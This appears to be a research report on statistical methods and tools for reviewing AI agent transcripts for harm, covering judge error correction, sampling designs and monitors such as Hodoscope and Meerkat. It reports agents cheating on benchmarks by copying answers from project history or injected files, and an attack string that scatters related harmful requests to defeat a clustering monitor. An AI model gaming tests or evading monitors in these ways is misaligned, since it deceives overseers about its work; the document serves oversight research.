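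Using error rates measured on another model's transcripts can be just as misleading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade two small models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, the more accurate model appeared 33 points less accurate than the other under one judge and 22 points less accurate under the second, and neither 95% interval included zero. Both judges were much worse at grading one model than the other. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but produced intervals about 100 points wide. A team that compares two versions of an agent should therefore measure the judge's errors on both.

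Measuring a judge's consistency can't replace checking its verdicts against trusted labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of required points. Claude marked 10.4% of the missing points as present, but only 0.1% of the present points as missing. A common measure of internal consistency was 0.52 for both Claude's verdicts and error-free labels, so it did not reveal these errors.

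### Two-stage review

A team can remove false alarms instead of estimating how many there are. In two-stage review, a reviewer checks every transcript the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest.

Checking the 118 flagged transcripts reduces the count to the 18 that are harmful, but doesn't find the two harmful transcripts the judge missed. Transluce's check on severe verdicts has the same limit. A sample of the unflagged transcripts can be used to estimate the misses. If the reviewer reads 382 of the 9,882 unflagged transcripts, each harmful one found counts as about 26. Adding these to the 18 gives an estimate that averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 7.

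That plan covers 500 transcripts, ten times as many as the reviewer's budget allows for reading in full. Checking flags can take much less reading if the judge points to the segments behind each one. At eleven segments per flag, the reviewer needs about 1,300 readings to check all 118 flags, which leaves enough of the budget to read 43 unflagged transcripts in full. The chance that these include either of the two missed cases is less than 1%, but they could still show if the judge were much worse. If it had missed 1,000 harmful transcripts, the reviewer would find about four of them.

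False alarms will survive the check if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines a small random sample of trusted labels with the judge's labels for the rest of the archive. It measures how far the judge's labels are from the trusted ones on average, then subtracts that difference:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \bar{\hat Y}_{\text{rest}} - \left(\bar{\hat Y}_{\text{labelled}} - \bar Y_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

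$\hat Y$ is the judge's label and $Y$ is the trusted label, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. A bar marks an average over either the transcripts with both labels ("labelled") or those with only the judge's label ("rest").

Suppose the judge flags 1.18% of an archive of 10,000 transcripts, and a reviewer who labels 500 random transcripts finds five false alarms and no misses. Five in 500 is 1%, and subtracting that from 1.18% gives an estimate of 0.18%, or 18 harmful transcripts. Four false alarms in the sample would have given an estimate of 38 harmful transcripts, and six would have given −2.

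A refinement called PPI++ lets the team decide how much to rely on the judge:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI++}} = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat Y}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{\hat Y}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 uses the trusted labels alone. The team picks the value that minimises the variance.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these estimators on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. It used three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes each, and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. In each of 1,000 random splits, the estimators could use only 10% of the human votes. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were on average 0.27–0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35–0.44 with plain PPI and 0.76–0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is most of the possible range. In three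 of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the intervals for the judges' uncorrected win rates never contained the true value.

These win rates were all close to 50%, and the simulations by Chen and colleagues covered prevalences from 10% to 90%. Their variance formulas give very different results for the running example with 500 trusted labels.

| Use of 500 trusted labels | Standard deviation of the estimated number of harmful transcripts |
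|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 52 |
| Plain PPI | 46 |
| Trusted labels alone | 20 |
| PPI++ | 19 |
| Two-stage review (118 flagged, 382 unflagged) | 7 |

Plain PPI is worse than ignoring the judge, because each false alarm in the labelled sample shifts the estimate by 20. The best $\lambda$ is about 0.15, so PPI++ gives the judge little weight. The Rogan-Gladen figure is optimistic, because 500 random transcripts have a 36% chance of including no harmful ones, and the team could not then estimate recall.

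Two-stage review does much better because it uses the judge to decide which transcripts get trusted labels. Improving the estimator helps less. Shen and colleagues use the trusted labels to limit the judge's error rates to a plausible range. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence.

### False alarms in occupancy models

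The basic occupancy model doesn't account for false positives, so it counts every flagged transcript as harmful. Suppose the judge makes two independent passes over the running example. About 17 transcripts get two flags and 201 get one. Nearly all the single flags are false alarms, but the model counts them as harmful transcripts that the other pass missed. It estimates the detection rate at 15% when the true rate is 90%, and the total at about 800 harmful transcripts when there are only 20.

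Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors*, add the missing rate. If transcript $i$ receives $y_i$ flags in $K$ passes, the likelihood is

$$L(\psi,p,f) \propto \prod_i \left[\psi\,p^{y_i}(1-p)^{K-y_i} + (1-\psi)\,f^{y_i}(1-f)^{K-y_i}\right]$$

where $\psi$ is occupancy and $p$ is the detection probability. The first term covers the possibility that the transcript is harmful, and the second that it is harmless. Setting $f$ to zero gives the basic model. With three unknowns, the team needs at least three passes.

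In simulations with five visits per site, a true occupancy of 60% and a detection probability of 0.6, the basic model estimated occupancy at 70% when the false positive rate was 5% and at 78% when it was 10%. The new model's estimates averaged 60%.

Flag counts alone are not enough to identify the harmful group. A detection rate of 70%, a false positive rate of 40% and occupancy of 80% fit any data exactly as well as a detection rate of 40%, a false positive rate of 70% and occupancy of 20%. Royle and Link resolve the ambiguity by assuming that detection is more likely than a false alarm.

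In a survey of ovenbirds, allowing for false positives reduced the estimated share of sites occupied from 84% to about 43%. But a trained observer is unlikely to mistake the ovenbird's distinctive call, so the birds may have been almost everywhere and harder to hear at some sites. Royle and Link point out that the data cannot distinguish false positives from this variation in how easily the birds are heard. Similarly, a transcript flagged in one of five passes might be harmless, or it might contain harm that is hard to recognise.

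Miller, Nichols and colleagues (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, add data that can separate the two kinds of error. In one design, surveyors mark some detections as certain, for example because they saw the animal instead of just its tracks. For transcripts, a flag might be certain if the court office confirms that it received a false declaration. If a share $b$ of correct flags is certain, the probabilities for each pass are:

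| Transcript | No flag | Uncertain flag | Certain flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | $1-f$ | $f$ | 0 |
| Harmful | $1-p$ | $(1-b)p$ | $bp$ |

In the other design, surveyors add a second method that never gives false positives, such as catching the animals. They don't have to use it at every site, provided the sites where they do are representative, but they need at least three visits in total across both methods. For transcripts, the second method could be a reviewer who checks a random subset against outside records.

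Miller and colleagues tested both designs on recorded frog calls played at known sites. The basic model overestimated occupancy by nearly 80%, while both new models were highly accurate even when a small portion of the correct detections were certain. In simulations, the basic model's bias was largest when occupancy was low. Adding visits increased this bias, while adding sites did little to reduce it.

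### When reviewers disagree about what is harmful

All these corrections assume that each transcript is either harmful or harmless, and that a trusted reviewer can tell which. Many errors occur on transcripts where this is unclear. Dobi and colleagues report that false positives at Pinterest were rarely harmless content and typically close to the policy line. A majority vote of three people was more accurate than a single review in both policy areas they tested, raising recall by about three percentage points and lowering the false positive rate by one to two points.

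Majority voting cannot settle whether an action is harmful when the rules don't specify it. Suppose the running example also has 50 transcripts in which the agent ticked a box stating that the office manager had read a website's terms, when the manager had not. The archive has 70 harmful transcripts under a strict rule that counts these 50, and 20 under a lenient rule that does not. If each reviewer is equally likely to decide either way on each of the 50, a single reviewer reports 45 on average, and so does a majority of three. Capture-recapture with two such reviewers gives about 62, because it treats each disagreement as a harmful transcript that one reviewer missed. None of these figures is correct under either rule, and labelling more transcripts would not fix the problem.

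The team can report the 20 clear cases and the 50 borderline ones separately while it decides on a rule. Pinterest's policy specialists sort recurring violations in its samples into unclear policy, new threats and labelling errors, each of which needs a different response. When the rule changes, the team should relabel some older samples so that a stricter definition of harm isn't mistaken for a change in the agents' behaviour.

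## What have tests of guided review shown?

In 2026, researchers tested three systems that choose what a reviewer should examine next. ACORN works on wildlife recordings, while Hodoscope and Meerkat work on agent transcripts. ACORN and Hodoscope greatly reduced the amount of review needed to reach their goals. Meerkat found real cheating that earlier audits had missed, but on benchmarks it often did no better than simpler methods. None of the systems gives each item a known chance of selection, so Horvitz-Thompson weights cannot be applied to their results.

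### ACORN: which recording should an expert check next?

*Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) presents ACORN, which is designed for ecologists with more recordings than they can check. A classifier has already scored every recording for signs of a species. ACORN combines these scores with an occupancy model, which separates how often a species is present from how often a survey detects it. A site is the location of one recorder or camera. A visit is one sound recording, typically ten minutes long, or one day of images.

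The score model assumes that scores follow one bell curve when the species is absent from a recording and a higher one when it is present:

$$s \mid \text{absent} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_0,\sigma_0^2), \qquad s \mid \text{present} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_1,\sigma_1^2), \qquad \mu_1 > \mu_0$$

Dividing the height of the upper curve at a given score by the height of the lower one gives the *Bayes factor*, $B$, which measures how strongly that score points to the species. At an occupied site, ACORN multiplies the odds that a recording contains the species by this factor:

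$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times B$$

Here $p$ is the chance before taking the score into account and $P$ is the chance afterwards. Suppose a bird is audible in 20% of the recordings from an occupied site, so the odds are 1 to 4. A score that is eight times as likely in recordings with the bird as in those without it raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Once an expert checks the recording, the expert's label replaces the score.

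An earlier model fitted the score curves and the occupancy model together. Haucke and colleagues fitted the curves separately because, for most species, recordings without the species scored higher at occupied sites than at sites where nobody had found it. A joint fit tends to shift the curves to match this pattern, which distorts the occupancy estimates.

### Expected information gain

ACORN picks the next recording by *expected information gain*, the average amount by which a review should reduce uncertainty. It counts only uncertainty about quantities the ecologist wants to know:

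$$\mathrm{TargetEIG}(a) = H[\phi \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{f}\,H[\phi \mid D, f]$$

$D$ is the data so far, and $f$ is the label the expert might give to recording $a$. The target $\phi$ contains each site's chance of being occupied and the effects of conditions such as elevation and time of day. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely and zero when the answer is certain.

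For example, suppose a site has a 50% chance of being occupied, and a given recording has an 80% chance of containing the bird if the site is occupied. The expert has a 40% chance of hearing the bird, which would confirm that the site is occupied. Otherwise, the chance that the site is occupied falls to one in six, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. The review therefore reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to an average of $0.6 \times 0.65$, or 0.39 bits, for an expected gain of 0.61 bits.

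Another recording might be just as hard to predict but come from a site where the expert has already heard the bird. Checking it would reveal nothing new about whether that site is occupied, so a rule that always chose the least predictable recording could waste many reviews.

### How many reviews ACORN saved

Haucke and colleagues tested the method on 50 bird species recorded at 104 sites and on 25 species photographed by camera traps. The data were already fully labeled, so they could simulate an expert's review by revealing a few labels at a time. They counted how many reviews it took to match an occupancy model fitted to all the labels. A match required similar occupancy estimates, a similar ranking of sites, and the same conclusions about which conditions affect occupancy and detection.

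The table gives the number of reviews per species needed to meet all four requirements, measured as the largest of the four medians. Every row uses the classifier's scores as evidence.

| Order of review | Birds, from 1,302 recordings | Camera traps, from up to 2,365 days of images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 405 | 300 |
| Highest score first | 175 | 125 |
| Most information about the whole model | 95 | 75 |
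| Most information about the target (ACORN) | 75 | 50 |

Checking 75 bird recordings takes 12.5 hours, compared with 217 hours for all 1,302. Much of the saving comes from the scores themselves. With random review and no scores, the occupancy model needed 535 reviews per bird species and 825 per camera-trap species.

Highest-score-first did well because most recordings do not contain the species, and the classifier is good at giving high scores to the ones that do. A confirmed find proves that a site is occupied and helps to estimate detection. This simple rule needed only 35 reviews to meet one of the four requirements for birds, the one for conclusions about detection, while ACORN needed 50.

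Highest-score-first review can be repetitive because the highest scores often belong to recordings whose labels the model could already predict, or to several recordings from one site. ACORN is therefore ahead on small budgets, but highest-score-first catches up as confirmed finds accumulate. An oversight team would see the same repetition if it kept reading high-scoring segments from a transcript it already knew to be harmful.

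Haucke and colleagues also compared three rules for deciding when to stop:

1. Stop when a standard diagnostic indicates that the model-fitting procedure has converged.
2. Stop after two rounds in a row in which even the best remaining review would add little information.
3. Stop after two rounds in a row in which the estimates hardly change.

Convergence was a poor reason to stop reviewing, because a model can fit properly while new labels are still changing its conclusions. The other two rules better indicated how much further review would help. Both need a threshold. A strict threshold uses more of the review budget, while a loose one ends the review before some conclusions have settled. Haucke and colleagues compared thresholds after the simulated reviews had finished, so a team would still have to choose one without knowing the right answer.

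ACORN's results do not extend to very rare events. Haucke and colleagues left out the rarest species, which are hard to model even with complete labels. The least common bird they kept was in 20 of the 1,302 recordings, or 1.5%. Harmful segments in the running example are about 500 times rarer. The labels also contained mistakes, as some high-scoring images marked as lacking a species turned out to show it.

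### Hodoscope: what does one group of agents do differently?

ACORN needs a classifier that already recognises what the ecologist is looking for, whereas Hodoscope, by Zhong and colleagues, is for problems nobody has described yet. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair software, some agents had copied the correct repair from the project's history with the `git log` command. When Zhong and colleagues showed one of these actions to Claude Opus 4.6, it classified the action as "a routine investigation step". Claude identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the loophole.

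Hodoscope assumes that misbehaviour is often more common in one group of runs than in others. The groups might be different models on one task, or one model on different tasks. It works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summary omits the names of files and projects, so that similar actions in different projects look alike.
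2. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers, and an algorithm uses these to place the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
3. Hodoscope estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map.
4. It subtracts the average density of the other groups.
5. It ranks the actions for a person to read.

For group $g$ and a point $x$ on the map, the subtraction in step 4 is

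$$\Delta_g(x) = \hat f_g(x) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g}\hat f_{g'}(x)$$

where $\hat f_g$ is the density of group $g$ and $K$ is the number of groups. If three models have densities of 0.30, 0.04 and 0.02 at some point, the difference for the first is $0.30 - 0.03$, or 0.27. A large positive value marks something that this model does much more than the others.

The ranking also favours variety. At each step, Hodoscope picks the action with the highest value of

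$$w\big(\Delta_g(x_i)\big)\times \min_{j \in S}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$$

Here $w$ rescales the density difference to between 0 and 1, and the second factor is the distance to the nearest action already picked. An action with a weight of 0.9 that lies 0.1 from the nearest picked action scores 0.09. Another action with a weight of 0.5 at a distance of 1 scores 0.5, so the reviewer sees it first.

### Hodoscope's results

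Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a person would read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour. They used three collections with more than 63,000 actions in total. In Commit0, agents rewrite code that the benchmark has deleted from a project. ImpossibleBench contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The third collection compares a model called iQuest with four others on SWE-bench.

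| Version | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without density, choosing only for variety | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard clustering method (HDBSCAN) | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Uniform random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The results are averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the data. Hodoscope reached the first problem 6 to 23 times as fast as uniform sampling. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where misbehaviour was rarest, at 1.1% of actions. Without the comparison, results there also varied widely from run to run. Choosing actions only for variety worked less well than choosing them at random, probably because it leads reviewers to isolated oddities, while the misbehaviour in these collections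 formed clusters.

The saving may be smaller in practice, because the ranks count only actions from the group that contained the misbehaviour. A reviewer who did not know which group that was would have to work through each group's list in turn. The measure also stops at the first find, so it shows how quickly a reviewer learns that a problem exists, but not how many cases they would eventually find.

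Hodoscope uncovered a previously unreported loophole in the Commit0 benchmark. Its map showed an unusual cluster of commands that MiniMax-M2.5 had used to search a project's history. The project's code had been deleted but remained in the history, where the agent could copy it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the reported scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 tasks. A loss of 12.5 points would then be only two tasks, and some of that could be chance.

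A team can also use such finds to improve its monitor. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to the monitor's instructions, which raised the AUC of GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, from 62% to 68%. But with the same examples, the share of cheating that GPT-5.4-mini caught at a 5% false positive rate fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made the model focus too narrowly on particular tricks. Teams should therefore retest a monitor after adding examples, even correct ones.

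### When there is nothing to compare

Hodoscope needs at least two groups, and the misbehaviour must be more common in one of them. If a faulty instruction affected every model equally, the densities would cancel out. A harmful action that occurs in only one run may also be too isolated to form a visible cluster.

Both limits matter in the running example. Suppose the twelve linked transcripts all come from one model version that produced a quarter of the archive. Their 36 harmful segments would make up about 0.007% of that version's actions, roughly 150 times rarer than the cheating in ImpossibleBench. Hodoscope might still separate them if they looked very different from everything else, but no test has shown this. The eight unrelated cases would probably not stand out. The team would also need a language model to summarise two million segments, though the weaker models in the test did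 this almost as well as the stronger ones.

### Meerkat: searching across transcripts

Some harm is visible only when a reviewer reads several transcripts together. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, gives an example with two user requests. One is for a script that encrypts files and saves the key, and the other is for a web page that tells the reader to pay for that key. Each request might pass as ordinary work, but the script and the page together make ransomware.

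Stein and colleagues call such a set of transcripts a *witness*. Their system, Meerkat, groups similar transcripts into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones. It then gives an agent the clusters and a written rule, such as a ban on requests that combine to cause harm. The agent can skip clusters that look harmless, read suspicious ones closely and compare transcripts across clusters. Finally, it scores every transcript on how likely it is to belong to a witness.

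Because the agent chooses its route as it goes, nobody can work out afterwards how likely it was to reach a given transcript.

### Meerkat's benchmark results

The hardest tests used archives of about 120 or 600 transcripts, with six related requests hidden among harmless ones. The table gives the *average precision*, which is 1 if all the harmful transcripts rank above all the harmless ones. A random ranking would score about 0.05 in the smaller archives and 0.01 in the larger ones. The last column gives the best result from three simpler monitors, which score transcripts one at a time or combine evidence from several by a fixed procedure.

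| Harm and archive size | Model | Meerkat | Agent without clusters | Best simpler monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, 120 | Qwen3.5 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Cyberattack, 120 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Cyberattack, 600 | Qwen3.5 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Cyberattack, 600 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Biological, 120 | Qwen3.5 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Biological, 120 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
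| Biological, 600 | Qwen3.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Biological, 600 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Meerkat is clearly ahead in two of the eight rows, clearly behind in three and about level in the others. The abstract's claim of a significant improvement over baseline monitors is fair for some settings but not for the whole table. Letting an agent search the archive often helps a great deal, but the evidence for clustering is weaker, because an agent without clusters sometimes did much better.

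Meerkat's scores fall steeply as the archive grows. With Qwen3.5, average precision on cyberattacks drops from 0.84 to 0.10, or about eightfold. Some of this decline is expected, because harmful transcripts are five times rarer in the larger archives and a random ranking would score a fifth as much. Even the largest of these archives is much smaller than the 10,000 transcripts in the running example.

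When a reviewer can recognise the harm from one transcript, searching across transcripts adds less. On ImpossibleBench, Meerkat had the highest average precision in five of eight comparisons, and its scores held up as archives grew from 10 to 100 transcripts. But a simpler monitor was better in all eight at detecting whether an archive contained any cheating. On another collection of cheating agents, Meerkat and a monitor that read each transcript separately did about equally well. On a test of covert sabotage, Meerkat scored 0.86 and the simpler monitor scored 0.84.

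More computation helped in one difficult case. Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat with GPT-5.4 on an archive of 600 transcripts, ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. To count as a success, a run needed only an AUC above 50%, which is better than guessing. The success rate rose from 10% at the lowest level to 50% at the highest, which used 13 times as many tokens. Successful runs typically scored above 65%.

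Repeated searches that each use fewer tokens might do just as well. If each has an independent 10% chance of success, 13 of them have a 75% chance of at least one success and use about as many tokens as one search at the highest level. But the team would then have 13 rankings and no easy way to tell which to trust.

### Real cases and deliberate evasion

The best evidence for Meerkat comes from archives with no planted examples. Stein and colleagues used it on transcripts from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of command-line tasks. The top-ranked entry loaded extra instruction files into the agent's prompt, and on two tasks these files contained the graded answer. Stein and colleagues confirmed that nine of the entry's 364 successful transcripts had injected answers.

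They also replaced the entry's results on the 110 transcripts that mentioned these files with those of the next-best entry using the same model. The entry's pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and its rank fell from first to fourteenth. These drops may overstate the effect of the cheating, because many of the files appeared to contain only ordinary guidance.

On CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, Meerkat found 16 transcripts with cheating among 464 successful runs, about four times the rate earlier audits reported. Stein and colleagues checked the 16 transcripts by hand. Not all the other runs were labelled, so 16 is a minimum and the 3.4% rate is not an estimate of prevalence. Meerkat also found the first documented case of cheating on BountyBench, in which an agent built a fake demonstration instead of attacking the real program.

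An attacker who understands the clustering can defeat it. Stein and colleagues added to each harmful request a short string of text optimised to scatter related requests across the clusters. In ten cyberattack cases, this reduced average precision from 0.10 to 0.01, close to that of a random ranking. The attacker in this test had full access to the model that measured similarity, which a real attacker might not have.

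*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a follow-up by one of Meerkat's developers, presents a method that monitors groups of users instead of single transcripts. Its advantage also narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. It caught ordinary attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because attackers reused variants of the same attack across accounts. This is encouraging for any method that searches for cases related to one already found.

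### Choosing what to read with less computation

A team may not need a language model to select transcripts. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) uses simple rules to detect signs such as failed actions, repeated loops and exhausted resources. In a study on τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, people judged 82% of the transcripts selected this way to be informative, compared with 74% for a simpler filter and 54% for random selection. Informative here means that a transcript could help developers improve an agent, so the study does not show how well the rules find harm. An agent that did harm without errors or loops might not trigger any of the rules.

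Other methods choose passages *within* a transcript. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), a model judges a run without receiving the transcript at the start. It must first list the violations that seem possible for the task. It can then use tools to open individual steps, and it must cite the steps that support each finding. It may also follow up anything it notices that isn't on the list. This could save a lot of reading in a 200-segment transcript, but the model may never open a step that its list gave it no reason to suspect.

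In *SearchAuditor* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 read each failed run and proposed passages that might contain the error. One person then checked every proposal and could correct, move or discard it. The runs averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, too long for people to read from start to finish. People work much faster this way, but a team that used the method for oversight would need a separate random check of the passages the model did not propose.

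Careful selection does not always help. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared evenly spaced screenshots with screenshots from informative moments, such as typing or switching between apps. With a limit of 48 screenshots, only 12 of 931 runs were long enough for the choice to matter. The judge got 10 of the 12 right with even spacing and 11 with informative moments. A limit of eight screenshots affected 62% of runs, and the researchers still concluded that even spacing did not hold the judge back. However, the test mainly involved short runs, and a harmful action three segments long is much easier to skip in a run of 200 segments.

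In *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model processes the entire transcript, rather than selected parts, and compresses signs of risk into 16 learned vectors. A second model then judges the full transcript using these vectors as a guide. As test conversations grew longer, the measured safety rate fell from 79% to 76% with TRACE and from 78% to 55% with a method that updated a running memory. TRACE could serve as a better monitor, but it has no sampling design and does not reduce the amount of text a model must process.

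### First find, total finds or an estimate

The results are hard to compare directly because each method is designed for a different goal. The table also includes three methods that select at random with known probabilities.

| Method | What it tries to improve | Known inclusion probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | Speed of the first find | No |
| Meerkat | Ranking of all harmful transcripts | No |
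| ACORN | Precision of a model's estimates | No |
| Sampling by scanner flag (Mohl and colleagues) | Estimates of flaws and of scanner accuracy | Yes |
| Stratified importance sampling | Precision of an error rate | Yes |
| Uniform sampling, as in *Wink* | Estimate of prevalence | Yes |

ACORN uses a model of scores and occupancy to describe the recordings that nobody checked, so it can produce estimates without inclusion probabilities. If that model is wrong, weighting cannot correct the estimates.

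Mohl and colleagues give the most direct example of guided transcript review that still supports an ordinary estimate. People read a stratified sample of 333 of the 1,081 transcripts to check whether agents could reach the answers to a test. Counting a transcript if either of two scanners flagged it caught an estimated 75% of these flaws (95% interval, 63% to 88%). Averaging the two scanners' severity grades and rounding down caught only 39% but raised far fewer false alarms. The reviewers could see the scanners' output while labeling, so their labels may agree with the scanners more than independent labels would.

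*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) tests a known-probability design that divides items into strata and samples unequally within them. For a deployed classifier that was wrong less than 0.5% of the time, 500 labels chosen this way were more than six times as efficient as 500 chosen uniformly. The data were not agent transcripts, and the classifier's errors were far more common than harmful segments are in the running example.

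A uniform sample may be enough when misbehaviour is common. *Wink* (2026) applied automated classifiers to 10% of a coding agent's daily traffic, about 8,000 transcripts. In a separate random sample from five weeks of use, about 29% of transcripts showed misbehaviour, mostly failures to follow instructions and failed tool calls. At that rate, even 100 random transcripts would contain about 29 cases.

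A team can treat the ranking from a search tool such as Meerkat as a risk score and use it to draw a stratified sample with known selection probabilities. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the ranking is poor, as long as the team finalizes the ranking before drawing the sample.

### Adaptive cluster sampling is untested on agent transcripts

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used adaptive cluster sampling or an occupancy model on agent transcripts. The formulas hold for any archive that meets their assumptions, but nobody has shown how well real transcripts meet them. The closest evidence comes from ACORN's wildlife data and from tools such as Meerkat, which search near promising transcripts without a fixed design.

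*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does borrow a related method from ecology. It samples changes to a model's prompt and uses capture-recapture to estimate how many useful changes it has not yet found. The calculation comes from the statistician Anne Chao. If $f_1$ kinds of thing have turned up exactly once and $f_2$ kinds exactly twice, the number of kinds still unseen is at least about

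$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

An oversight team could apply this to kinds of harm. If a random sample contained four kinds once each and two kinds twice each, the formula would give an estimate of at least $16/4$, or four, kinds not yet seen. The team should count only cases from the random sample, because searching around each find would turn many single sightings into repeated ones and make the estimate too low.

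Researchers could test adaptive cluster sampling on the runs that Rahman and colleagues have already labelled step by step, revealing the labels gradually as Haucke and colleagues did. They could simulate a review by drawing random steps and checking the neighbours of each mistake, then compare the number of mistakes found and the error of the estimate with those from uniform sampling.

That simulation would test searches within a run, for mistakes that are much more common than serious harm. Testing searches across runs would require an archive that also records which cases shared a cause. As de Souza and colleagues note, the design is effective only with some prior knowledge of how the population clusters, perhaps from a preliminary survey. Researchers should therefore choose the neighbour relation using one part of the archive and test it on another. If they chose it after seeing all the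 labels, the design would look better than it could be in real use.

An occupancy model would need a different test, with several independent passes over the same transcripts and a trusted answer key. Researchers could then compare the occupancy model's estimate of missed cases with the true number, and repeat the comparison with two similar language models as reviewers and with a person and a language model. If shared blind spots are as serious as experiments on other tasks suggest, the estimate should be more accurate when the reviewers are a person and a language model.

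## When can a team stop, and what can it conclude from finding nothing?

When a search finds no harm, the team can calculate an upper limit on how much harm could remain. The limit depends on how many units the team drew at random and on how often its reviewers recognise harm. When harm is rare, the limit is often far above the true number. Whether to stop also depends on how much effort further reading would take and how much damage a missed case would do.

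### The rule of three

Suppose a share $\theta$ of the archive is harmful, and a reviewer who never misses anything reads $n$ random units. The chance of finding nothing is $(1-\theta)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $\theta$ at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons who reported operations without complications, provided $n$ was above 30. Each tenfold reduction in the limit requires ten times as many readings. *R-BED* (2026) uses the exact formula to calculate that 29 clean trials put the rate below 10%, 299 below 1%, and 2,995 below 0.1%. For 90% confidence,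 the 3 becomes 2.3.

In the running example, finding nothing in 10,000 random segments gives an upper limit of 0.03%, or 600 harmful segments, when the true number is 60. A clean sample would occur 74% of the time with 60 harmful segments in the archive and 86% of the time with 30, so it barely helps the team tell these two cases apart. Kaur shows the same problem in safety tests. If a clean run of 520 prompts is the only evidence, a harm rate of 1% is about 14 times less plausible than a rate of 0.5%, but a rate of 0.1% is only 1.3 times less plausible than 0.05%.

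The rule requires independent draws. A team that reads 2,000 segments from ten complete transcripts has made only ten independent draws, so even if it finds no harm, up to 26% of transcripts could be harmful.

A team might read 3,000 transcripts to check that fewer than 0.1% are harmful. Finding a harmful transcript wouldn't prove that the rate is 0.1% or more. If the true rate were 0.05%, the team would still find at least one 78% of the time. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens* makes the same point about disease surveys.

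A team that looks for several kinds of harm needs a stricter rule. Suppose it checks for ten kinds, finds two of them and wants one limit that covers each of the other eight. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple limit of $\ln(M/0.05)/n$ for $M$ kinds, which is $5.3/n$ for ten. The team must set $M$ to ten, not eight, because the sample determined which kinds were left over.

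### When reviewers miss harm

If reviewers recognise a harmful unit with probability $p$, a random unit produces a find with probability $\theta p$. The rule of three then limits $\theta p$ to $3/n$, so

$$\theta \le \frac{3}{np}$$

With a detection probability of 0.6, the limit is $5/n$. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* uses a fuller formula that also allows for false positives, but a team that checks every flag carefully can usually ignore them.

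Suppose reviewers with a detection probability of 0.6 read 3,000 of 10,000 transcripts and find nothing. The formula gives a limit of 0.17%, or about 17 harmful transcripts, which is slightly too high because the team has read a large part of the archive. A more exact limit is 15, because the team catches any given harmful transcript with probability $0.3 \times 0.6$, or 0.18, and would miss all 15 with probability $0.82^{15}$, or about 5%. Perfect reviewers would have lowered the limit to eight. Either way, reading 3,000 transcripts would take 600,000 segment readings, 60 times the budget.

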